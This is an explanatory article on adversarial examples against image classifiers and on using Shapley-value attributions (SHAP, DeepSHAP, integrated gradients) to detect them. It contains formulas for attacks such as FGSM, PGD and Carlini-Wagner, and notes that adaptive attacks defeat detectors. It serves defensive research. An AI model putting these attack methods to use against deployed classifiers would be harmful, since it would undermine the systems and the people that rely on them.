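# Shapley-value attributions as a defence against adversarial attacks on neural networks

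## Adversarial inputs and the Shapley value

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In a typical case, an image classifier labels a photograph a cat although any person would still recognise it as a car. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In a neural network, it divides one output among the pixels, words or internal neurons that produced it. Several groups have tried to build a defence on this division, using it either to look for inputs whose output divides up in an unusual way or to decide what to remove.

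Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists cases from 2004 in which researchers fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks. The attacks also work on physical objects. One team printed eyeglass frames that misled a facial-recognition system, and another stuck black and white stickers on road signs, which made a sign classifier fail.

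An adversarial example, as that taxonomy's glossary defines it, is any modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, whatever the size of the modification. Research on image classifiers adds a size limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a car with one of a cat. The 2025 edition covers attacks on classifiers at length. NIST (2026) opened a draft successor for comment on 9 November 2026 that concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, meaning software that takes self-directed actions towards a goal.

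### The definition and the three distances

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns a class $f(x)$. Suppose the correct class is $c$ and the classifier gets $x$ right. An attacker who adds a list of small changes $\delta$ has made an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq c \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the distance that measures the change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the class the attacker chose in advance.

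An attack should count as successful only if the classifier gets the original input $x$ right. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an attacker who can choose any wrong class needs no change for 20% of the images. A test that includes those images would count the model's existing mistakes as successful attacks.

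Most experiments use one of three distances. The $L_0$ distance is the number of features that changed. The $L_2$ distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature.

The three distances can differ greatly for the same change to an image. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale, brightness runs from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $L_0$ distance of 784, an $L_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the shift but not the single-pixel change, while an $L_0$ budget of 1 does the reverse. A budget can only be interpreted if the distance is known, and Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three is a perfect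 measure of what looks similar to a person.

### How attackers find the change

Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ features by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, and the weights have average size $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.05$, the score rises by 3.92, although no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply, and their evidence is the success of an attack that needs very little computation.

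That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the training cost $J$ with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to increase the error, and then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction at once:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,c)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon=0.25$, a maxout network (one of the architectures of the time) misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

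The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result to keep the total change within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a similar method that projects the input back into the permitted region after every step and works with either the $L_2$ or the $L_\infty$ distance.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that does the job. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give the $L_2$ version, which uses gradient descent to find the input $x'$ that minimises

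$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\ell(x'),\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Bigr).$$

Here $t$ is the target class, $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ before conversion to a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between staying close to the original input and fooling the network. The loss $\ell$ stops falling once the target class's score exceeds all others by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ produces examples that the network misclassifies with more confidence. Against an unprotected MNIST classifier, the attack needed an average $L_2$ change of 2.05, which is smaller than the $L_2$ change from shifting every pixel by 0.1.

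Success against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a defence works. FGSM was designed to be fast, and Carlini and Wagner report that most detectors that catch it fail against stronger attacks.

### What the attacker knows

All these attacks use gradients, so the attacker needs the network's parameters or a good substitute for them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and often trains a substitute network and attacks that instead. This works because an adversarial example built against one network frequently fools another, a property called transferability. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the network, for instance its architecture but not its parameters.

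Researchers define "white-box" attacks on defended systems differently, so "robust to white-box attacks" can describe a rather mild test or a very severe one. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, call an attack white-box when the attacker has full access to the classifier. None of the attacks in their experiments took account of their detector, and they leave attacks adapted to it for future work. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, and their definition includes adaptive attacks, which also exploit knowledge of the defence.

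It is safer to grade the two kinds of knowledge separately, as a review of the field, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), does. Carlini and Wagner use the same three grades for knowledge of the detector:

| Knowledge of the detector | What the attacker has | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The classifier, and no idea that a detector exists | Defence-unaware |
| Limited | The type of detector, but not its trained parameters or exact training data | Adaptive, by way of a substitute detector |
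| Perfect | The detector's parameters as well | Adaptive, aimed at classifier and detector together |

An attacker who knows all the classifier's parameters but does not suspect a detector is white-box with respect to the classifier and zero-knowledge with respect to the defence. A detector that misses this attacker's inputs also fails against better-informed attackers, who can run the same attack. Catching these inputs does not show that the detector would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied by designing attacks for each.

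### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group earns together when its members, called players, contribute unequally and their contributions overlap. A value function $v$ assigns to every subset $S$ of the players the amount $v(S)$ that the players in $S$ would earn by themselves.

For a neural network, the players are the features of one input, or the neurons of one layer, and $v(S)$ is the network's output, such as the score for "cat", when only the features in $S$ are present. The network needs a value for every feature, so reference values, called the baseline, replace the absent ones.

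When player $i$ joins a subset $S$, the amount earned changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. Its size depends on who is there already. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every order in which the players could join:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ players. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders.

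Four properties hold together for this rule and for no other:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the whole difference between the output with every feature present and the output with none.
- Symmetry: two players get the same value if they add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two. Anyone who adds the scores of two networks together can add their attributions too, provided both use the same features.

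A game with three features is small enough to work in full. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.8 for "cat", and cut the image into the left ear (A), the right ear (B) and a patch of wall (C). Suppose also that

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(A)=v(B)=0.6,\quad v(C)=0,$$
$$v(AB)=0.8,\quad v(AC)=v(BC)=0.6,\quad v(ABC)=0.8.$$

Either ear alone gets the score to 0.6, the second ear adds only 0.2, and the wall makes no difference. There are six orders of arrival, with these marginal contributions:

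| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The formula, which sums over subsets, gives the same result. For A, the terms are $\tfrac13(0.6)$ for joining nobody, $\tfrac16(0.2)$ for joining B, $\tfrac16(0.6)$ for joining C and $\tfrac13(0.2)$ for joining both, and they sum to 0.4. The Shapley values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 sum to 0.8, the full score.

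The leave-one-out score takes less computation than the Shapley value. It measures how much the output falls when one feature is removed and all the others are kept. Removing A lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.6, so A gets 0.2. B also gets 0.2, and C gets 0. These add up to 0.4, only half of the network's score, because the ears are partly redundant. When either ear is removed, the other still carries most of the evidence, so neither looks important. Leave-one-out scores satisfy symmetry, the null-player property and additivity, but not efficiency.

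Leave-one-out is attractive because it takes only $n+1$ runs of the network, whereas the exact Shapley value needs the output for all $2^n$ subsets of features. That is eight subsets for three features, but a 237-digit number for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so practical systems estimate Shapley values or substitute a method that needs less computation. The guarantees of the exact value need not carry over, so it matters which of these a "Shapley" defence computes. The four properties also do not determine the value function. A different baseline defines a different game for the same network and image, and its Shapley values may well be different.

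### Measuring a detector

A detector typically gives each input a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

Accuracy alone does not show the trade-off between catching adversarial inputs and wrongly flagging normal ones. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector that flags 20% of the adversarial inputs and no normal ones is 60% accurate. So is a detector that flags every adversarial input and 80% of the normal ones. An operator might find some use for the first but would quickly switch off the second.

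The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. Equivalently, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Say two normal inputs score 0.1 and 0.4, and two adversarial ones score 0.3 and 0.9. The adversarial input scores higher in three of the four adversarial-normal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

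AUC summarises a detector's performance across all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, most of which are too high for practical use. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs are adversarial and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 95 attacks but also flags 4,995 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would still leave 999 false alarms. Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Fidel and colleagues report AUC and the true-positive rates at a more lenient false-positive rate of 5%.

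Detection rates also depend on which inputs a test counts as adversarial. Fidel and colleagues kept a perturbed image only if the classifier assigned it to the attacker's target class, so their true-positive rate covers only successful attacks. It is not comparable with rates from tests that also include failed attempts.

### Flagging and repair

One of the two ways a defence can use attributions is to flag suspicious inputs. Suppose two images both score 0.8 for "cat". In the first, each ear contributes 0.4 and the wall contributes 0, while in the second, each ear contributes 0.1 and the wall contributes 0.6. The attributions distinguish the two images even though their scores are the same. The defence assumes that an attacker who has forced the output has not also reproduced the usual attributions, and whether this reliably holds is an empirical question.

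Fidel and colleagues detect adversarial images with SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for machine-learning models. They apply its DeepExplainer variant to the neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer, so the players are these neurons rather than pixels. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the layer has 64 neurons, and each neuron gets one estimated value per class. The resulting 640 numbers form the image's attribution signature. A second neural network learns from labelled signatures to tell normal images from adversarial ones, while the original classifier stays unchanged.

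The other way to use attributions is to repair the input or the model. The defender can mask or replace the input features that contribute most to a suspect decision and then run the classifier again, or suppress or retrain the neurons that contribute most to the model's errors under attack. Repair should be judged by how many attacked inputs the system then classifies correctly and how much accuracy it loses on normal ones, not by detection rates.

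Any repair also has to be compared with adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In an early trial by Goodfellow and colleagues, this reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion and name reduced accuracy as its limitation.

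## How Shapley attributions are computed for a neural network

Computing an exact Shapley value for $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs, or about a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard exact computation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of attribution methods. Grouping features into fewer, larger players doesn't reduce the number of runs enough. Cutting an image into an 8-by-8 grid leaves 64 players, which is also the number of neurons in the layer that Fidel and colleagues explain for CIFAR-10. At a billion runs a second, running all $2^{64}$ subsets would take about 585 years for a single image.

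Every practical system estimates Shapley values rather than computing them exactly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms and traces their differences to two decisions. The first is what to substitute for an absent feature, which determines the exact Shapley values. The second is how to avoid running the network on every subset of features, which determines how close the estimate comes to those values.

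### What it means for a feature to be absent

When the players are pixels, the defender overwrites the absent ones in the image. When they are neurons, the defender replaces each absent neuron's activation (its output number) and runs only the layers that follow.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, define the value of a subset $S$ as the output one would expect knowing only the features in $S$. They then simplify this twice:

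$$E[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]\;\approx\;E[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})]\;\approx\;f(x_S,E[z_{\bar S}]).$$

Here $x$ is the input to be explained, $z$ is a random input from the data, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The expression on the left, the conditional version, replaces the absent features only with values that fit the visible ones, which requires a good model of how pixels depend on one another. The middle expression, the marginal version, takes the replacements from randomly chosen background images, regardless of the visible features. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not. The expression on the right takes the replacements from a single average image, which is justified only if the features are independent and the network is linear.

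The linearity assumption can fail even in a single neuron. Most modern networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If two background images give it inputs of $-1$ and $1$, its average output is 0.5, but its output for the average image is 0.

Conditional Shapley values share credit among correlated features, including features the model ignores, so they are not always the best choice even when they can be computed. Chen, Covert and colleagues cite a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

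A fixed baseline creates a different problem, since a pixel that equals the baseline can't receive credit. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) compared an all-zero baseline with 1,000 random baselines on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Dark regions of the images received low attributions with the zero baseline, while the random baselines also gave credit to dark parts of the pictured objects.

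The choice can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example

$$f(x_p,x_q)=w(x_p-2)(x_q-3),\qquad x_p=3,\;x_q=4,$$

whose output is $w$. If the absent values are 2 and 3, either absence makes the product zero, and each feature gets $0.5w$. If both absent values are 1 instead, the four subsets have the values

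$$v(\varnothing)=2w,\quad v(p)=-2w,\quad v(q)=-w,\quad v(pq)=w.$$

Feature $p$ contributes $-4w$ when it arrives first and $2w$ when it arrives second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is $-w$. Feature $q$ contributes $-3w$ and $3w$, so its Shapley value is zero. The function and the input are the same in both cases.

Ren and colleagues also tested the usual replacements on images. They masked random cells of an 8-by-8 grid in 20 MNIST and 20 CIFAR-10 images and measured the interactions in each masked image, which are the parts of the output that groups of features produce only jointly. They then subtracted the level found in pure noise and divided the result by the interactions in the original image. This ratio is low if masking removes the old interactions without creating new ones.

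| Replacement for absent cells | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional samples | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Baseline learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Of the four standard replacements, the mean does best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10, so there is no safe default. The last row deserves less weight because Ren and colleagues train their baseline to suppress interactions and then score it by how few interactions remain.

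They also assume that a correct baseline exists, namely the one that leaves the simplest set of interactions. Sarpong and Commey disagree. In their example, $f=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ splits the credit equally, while a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives all of it to $x_2$, the only feature that changed. They consider both results valid answers to different questions. A detector can perhaps work under either view, provided that its operator uses the same baseline in training and in deployment, because changing the baseline can change the attribution signature of a normal image.

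### Sampling orders of arrival

A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be added, so it can be estimated by averaging over a random sample of orders. The procedure requires an input, a baseline and access to the network's output. For each sampled order, it starts from the baseline, switches the features to their real values one at a time and runs the network after each switch. The change in output is that feature's marginal contribution. After $K$ orders, the procedure averages each feature's contributions.

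One order takes $n+1$ runs of the network, which is 785 for an MNIST image, so 1,000 orders take 785,000 runs. For the marginal version, each order can start from a freshly drawn background image. The estimate is correct on average for any network, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

Antithetic sampling, also called paired sampling, improves the estimate with little extra computation by following each order with its reverse. In the cat example, the exact Shapley values are 0.4 for each ear (A and B) and 0 for the wall (C). The order A, B, C gives 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The reverse order gives 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. The average of the two is exact here because the only interaction is between two features, and each comes before the other once. Interactions among three or more features would leave some error.

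### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP recovers the same values by regression. It encodes each subset as a mask $z$, a list of ones for present features and zeros for absent ones, and runs the network on the masked input to get $v(z)$. It then fits the linear model

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

to these outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all the masks and the right weights, they are exactly the Shapley values. The weights are

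$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. With ten features, a mask with one feature present has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a mask with five. The empty and full masks have infinite weight, so the regression has to match them exactly. This fixes $\phi_0$ at the baseline output and makes the attributions add up to the whole difference from it.

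In the cat example, the six masks between empty and full all have weight 1/3. The coefficients have to sum to 0.8, and the best fit under that constraint is 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The linear model's predictions for individual subsets can still differ from the network's output. For the left ear alone, it predicts 0.4, while the network gives 0.6.

To explain an image, KernelSHAP samples $m$ masks and runs the network once for each, or $mB$ times if it averages over $B$ background images. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain MNIST digits. With fewer than 783 masks for 784 pixels, the regression doesn't have a unique solution unless the user adds a penalty on the coefficients. The penalty reduces noise but introduces bias. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), sampling each mask together with its complement ensures that every feature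 is present equally often and substantially improves the estimate.

Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several sampling methods on three datasets, using tree models, whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. KernelSHAP with paired masks converged fastest on the datasets with 10 and 79 features. On the dataset with 280 features, the methods that converged fastest treat each feature separately and take more samples for features whose contributions vary a lot. These tests don't show which method is best for an image classifier, which has more features and a very different structure.

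### The exact formula for a linear layer

In one common case, nobody needs to sample. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of neuron activations $a_i$ plus a constant,

$$f(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i a_i+b,$$

and absent neurons take their mean activations $\mu_i=E[a_i]$. The value of a subset is then

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}w_i a_i+\sum_{i\notin S}w_i\mu_i.$$

When neuron $i$ joins, its term changes from $w_i\mu_i$ to $w_i a_i$ and every other term stays as it was. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same whichever neurons are already present, and so is the average:

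$$\phi_i=w_i\bigl(a_i-E[a_i]\bigr).$$

The attributions start from $v(\varnothing)=b+\sum_i w_i\mu_i$. Lundberg and Lee give the starting value as $b$ alone, which is right only if the weighted means sum to zero, but their formula for $\phi_i$ is the same as the one above. Averaging over a background set gives the same result as using its mean. The conditional version can give a different result because correlated neurons share credit in it. Leave-one-out scores computed with the same means equal the Shapley values in this layer.

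Take two neurons with weights 2 and $-1$, a constant of 0.5, mean activations of 1 and 3, and actual activations of 4 and 1. The output is $8-1+0.5=7.5$, and the output with both neurons absent is $2-3+0.5=-0.5$. The attributions are

$$\phi_1=2(4-1)=6,\qquad \phi_2=-1(1-3)=2,$$

which add up to the difference of 8. The second neuron gets a positive attribution despite its negative weight, because it usually suppresses the output and here suppresses it less than usual. With zeros in place of the means, the attributions would be 8 and $-1$, and the second neuron would appear to count against the class.

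This case may cover much of what Fidel and colleagues' detector computes. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has a single fully connected layer, which turns the 64 penultimate activations into ten class scores. If the attributions explain the raw scores, the 640 numbers in the signature are these 64 activations minus their means, multiplied by fixed weights. The signature then contains no information that the activations lack, although a second network may learn more easily from it.

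The formula fails if the output being explained is a probability, because the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, levels off near 1. Capping the output in the example at 5 is a cruder way to get a similar effect. The first neuron then contributes 5.5 if it is added first and 3.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 4.5. The second contributes 2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its value is 1. The contributions again depend on the order, so the formula's answers of 6 and 2 are wrong.

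### DeepSHAP and DeepExplainer

Deeper networks alternate linear layers with non-linear units. DeepSHAP, which the SHAP software provides under the name DeepExplainer, explains each unit separately and combines the results in a backward pass. It builds on an older method called DeepLIFT. For one input $x$ and one baseline $x'$, the simpler of DeepLIFT's two rules, the Rescale rule, works as follows:

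1. Run the network on $x$ and on $x'$, and record each unit's incoming value, $h$ and $h'$.
2. Give each non-linear unit $g$ the multiplier $\dfrac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'}$, its average slope between the two values.
3. Go backwards from the output, multiplying weights and multipliers along every path and adding up the paths that lead to the same feature.
4. Multiply the total for feature $i$ by $x_i-x'_i$.

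The attributions add up to the exact difference in output, and all of them come from one backward pass. Sarpong and Commey describe the method as exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline. This is wrong, and a network with a single ReLU is enough to show it:

$$y=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad x=(2,1),\quad x'=(0,0).$$

The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1, and the Rescale rule attributes 2 to $x_1$ and $-1$ to $x_2$. The exact Shapley values depend on the output for each subset of features, which is 0 with neither feature, 2 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone and 1 with both. Depending on which feature is added first, $x_1$ contributes 2 or 1 and $x_2$ contributes 0 or $-1$, so the Shapley values are the averages, 1.5 and $-0.5$. The Rescale rule doesn't account for the case in which $x_2$ is added first and the ReLU keeps the output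 at 0.

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule reduces this error. It puts the inputs that push a unit up in one group and those that push it down in another, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups as if each were a single player, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to how much each one pushes. In the example each group has one member, so the rule gives the exact answer. With larger groups, the proportional division is an approximation. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested a variant of this rule on a ReLU with four inputs and found that its values were much closer to the exact ones than the Rescale rule's were.

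Lundberg and Lee originally used the average input as the only baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee proved that the marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed separately for each background image. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also warns against using a single average baseline for non-linear models. DeepSHAP therefore repeats the backward pass for each of $B$ background images and averages the results. This removes the error from using an average image, but the error from the backward rules remains because it need not cancel across baselines.

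Computing the attributions takes about $B$ forward and backward passes for each explained class, so a signature covering ten classes needs ten times as many backward passes. The user needs access to the network's weights and internal structure. With a fixed background set, the same input always gives the same attributions, but a different random draw of the set would change them somewhat.

A consistent bias in attributions can do less harm than noise. In one test, Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP, using 2,000 samples, and with a method that samples feature orders, using 4,000. They explained a neural network feeding into a tree model, hid all 60 features and restored them in order of estimated importance. Predictive performance recovered slightly faster with DeepSHAP's ranking than with the other two. The data were simulated and the true relationship was linear, which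 probably suited DeepSHAP.

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) replaces single activations with probability distributions that represent many subsets of features at once. Chen, Covert and colleagues report that it has less bias than DeepLIFT but needs between $n$ and roughly $n^2$ model evaluations for $n$ features. For a 784-pixel image, the upper figure is about 615,000 evaluations.

### Integrated and expected gradients

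Integrated gradients moves the whole input gradually from the baseline to its actual value. At each point on this straight line, the gradient shows how strongly the output responds to each feature. The attribution adds up these responses:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

This is the Aumann-Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. Imagine that each feature is divided into many small slices, and the slices of all the features are added in random order. When a fraction $t$ of all the slices has been added, about that fraction of every feature is present. The ordinary Shapley value instead includes cases with one feature fully present and another fully absent. In the ReLU example, $x_1-x_2$ never falls below zero along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, so integrated gradients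 also gives 2 and $-1$, whereas the Shapley values are 1.5 and $-0.5$. The two methods agree for a linear output with the same baseline.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, each of which costs one forward and one backward pass. Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, use such a sum in an attack detector:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x'+\frac{h}{m}(x-x')\Bigr).$$

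They call the results SHAP values, but this formula approximates the Aumann-Shapley value for a single baseline. Using too few steps adds further error. For $f=x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, each feature should get 0.5, but ten steps give 0.55 and a hundred give 0.505. Exact attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, so a user can spot this error by checking the total.

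Expected gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, averages over baselines as well. It repeatedly draws a background image $x'$ and a random position $t$ between 0 and 1, and averages

$$(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr).$$

Each draw requires one gradient, so 200 draws can cover 200 background images, whereas integrated gradients with 50 steps per image would need 10,000 gradients. Because the draws are random, the attributions add up to the right total only on average. More draws bring the estimate closer to an average of Aumann-Shapley values, which Chen, Lundberg and Lee regard as fundamentally different from SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey's description of the result as an estimator of the expected Shapley value is therefore too generous for a non-linear network.

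### Comparing the estimators

In the table, $n$ is the number of features or neurons, $B$ the number of background images, $K$ the number of sampled orders and $m$ the number of masks, steps or draws. A gradient or backward pass takes somewhat more computation than an ordinary run. The last column compares each estimate with the exact Shapley value when absent features are replaced in the same way, so it leaves out any error from a poor choice of baseline.

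| Method | Cost for one input | Random? | Access needed | Closeness to the exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | $2^n B$ runs | No | Outputs | Exact |
| Sampled orders | About $Kn$ runs | Yes | Outputs | Correct on average; the error shrinks as $K$ grows |
| KernelSHAP | $mB$ runs | Yes | Outputs | Approaches the exact value as $m$ grows |
| Linear-layer formula | One run | No | Activations, their means and the layer's weights | Exact for the raw score with marginal or mean replacement |
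| DeepSHAP | About $B$ forward and backward passes per class | Only in the choice of background set | Weights and internal structure | Biased for non-linear networks, however large $B$ is |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ gradients per class | No | Gradients | Approaches the Aumann-Shapley value, which can differ |
| Expected gradients | $m$ gradients per class | Yes | Gradients | Approaches an average of Aumann-Shapley values |

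## Why adversarial inputs change attributions

With a fixed baseline, any attack that changes a class's score also changes the Shapley values for that class, because they add up to the score minus the baseline score. If an attack lowers the score for "car" from 10 to 2, the attributions for "car" fall by 8 in total. A detector can't measure this fall because it receives the altered image without the original. If the network now labels the image "cat", the detector can catch the attack only if the attributions are unusual for an image with that label.

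Fidel and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to have unusual Shapley-value attributions because an attack replaces only some of the features behind a decision. Other researchers look for an explanation in how features act in combination. Neither explanation is well established, and both allow for attacks that a detector would miss.

### Robust and fragile features

Fidel and colleagues build on a 2019 argument by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that image classifiers use two kinds of features. Robust features, such as the wheels and windows of a car, survive small changes to the image. Non-robust (or fragile) features are faint patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines the two formally. A useful feature for class $c$ is a function $g_c$ of the image $x$ whose value correlates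 with $c$. Under an adversarial perturbation $\delta^*$, the feature is robust if $g_c(x+\delta^*)$ still correlates with $c$, and non-robust if it correlates with some other class.

The evidence for distinguishing robust from non-robust features comes from training networks on only one kind. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on non-robust features can classify well, and that ordinary training on only robust features gives good robustness.

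Fidel and colleagues use this to predict how an attack changes attributions. Erasing the wheels from a picture of a car would take a large change, so a small perturbation leaves them in place and replaces fragile car patterns with fragile cat patterns. The network then classifies the picture as a cat from a mixture of wheels and fragile cat patterns that normal pictures of cats rarely contain.

Fidel and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 car image that a targeted PGD attack made the network classify as a cat. They draw each attribution signature as a picture with one row per neuron and one column per class. Normal cars have five distinctive rows, with high values in the "automobile" and "truck" columns, while normal cats share a cluster of high values in the upper middle. The attacked car keeps two of the five car rows and gains part of the cat cluster. They suggest that the two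 surviving rows are robust car features, the three lost rows are fragile car features, and the gained part of the cluster is fragile cat features, but they call this "merely a speculation".

The reasoning is circular, because the only evidence that a row is robust is that it survived. A proper test would first measure, on one set of images, how far small perturbations can shift each neuron's activation, and then check on other images whether the hard-to-shift neurons keep their attributions under attack. If the signature explains raw scores from the linear layer, this test would not need Shapley values, because a row then fades exactly when the neuron's activation returns to its mean.

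Fidel and colleagues also projected all the CIFAR-10 signatures onto two dimensions with UMAP, a method for visualising high-dimensional data. The normal images formed ten clusters, one per class, and the adversarial ones formed an eleventh. This is stronger evidence that adversarial signatures are unusual than that they are mixtures. Ten classes allow 90 combinations of true and target class, so we might expect mixtures to be scattered between the class clusters rather than grouped together. However, UMAP can distort the distances between clusters, so the plot does not rule out mixtures.

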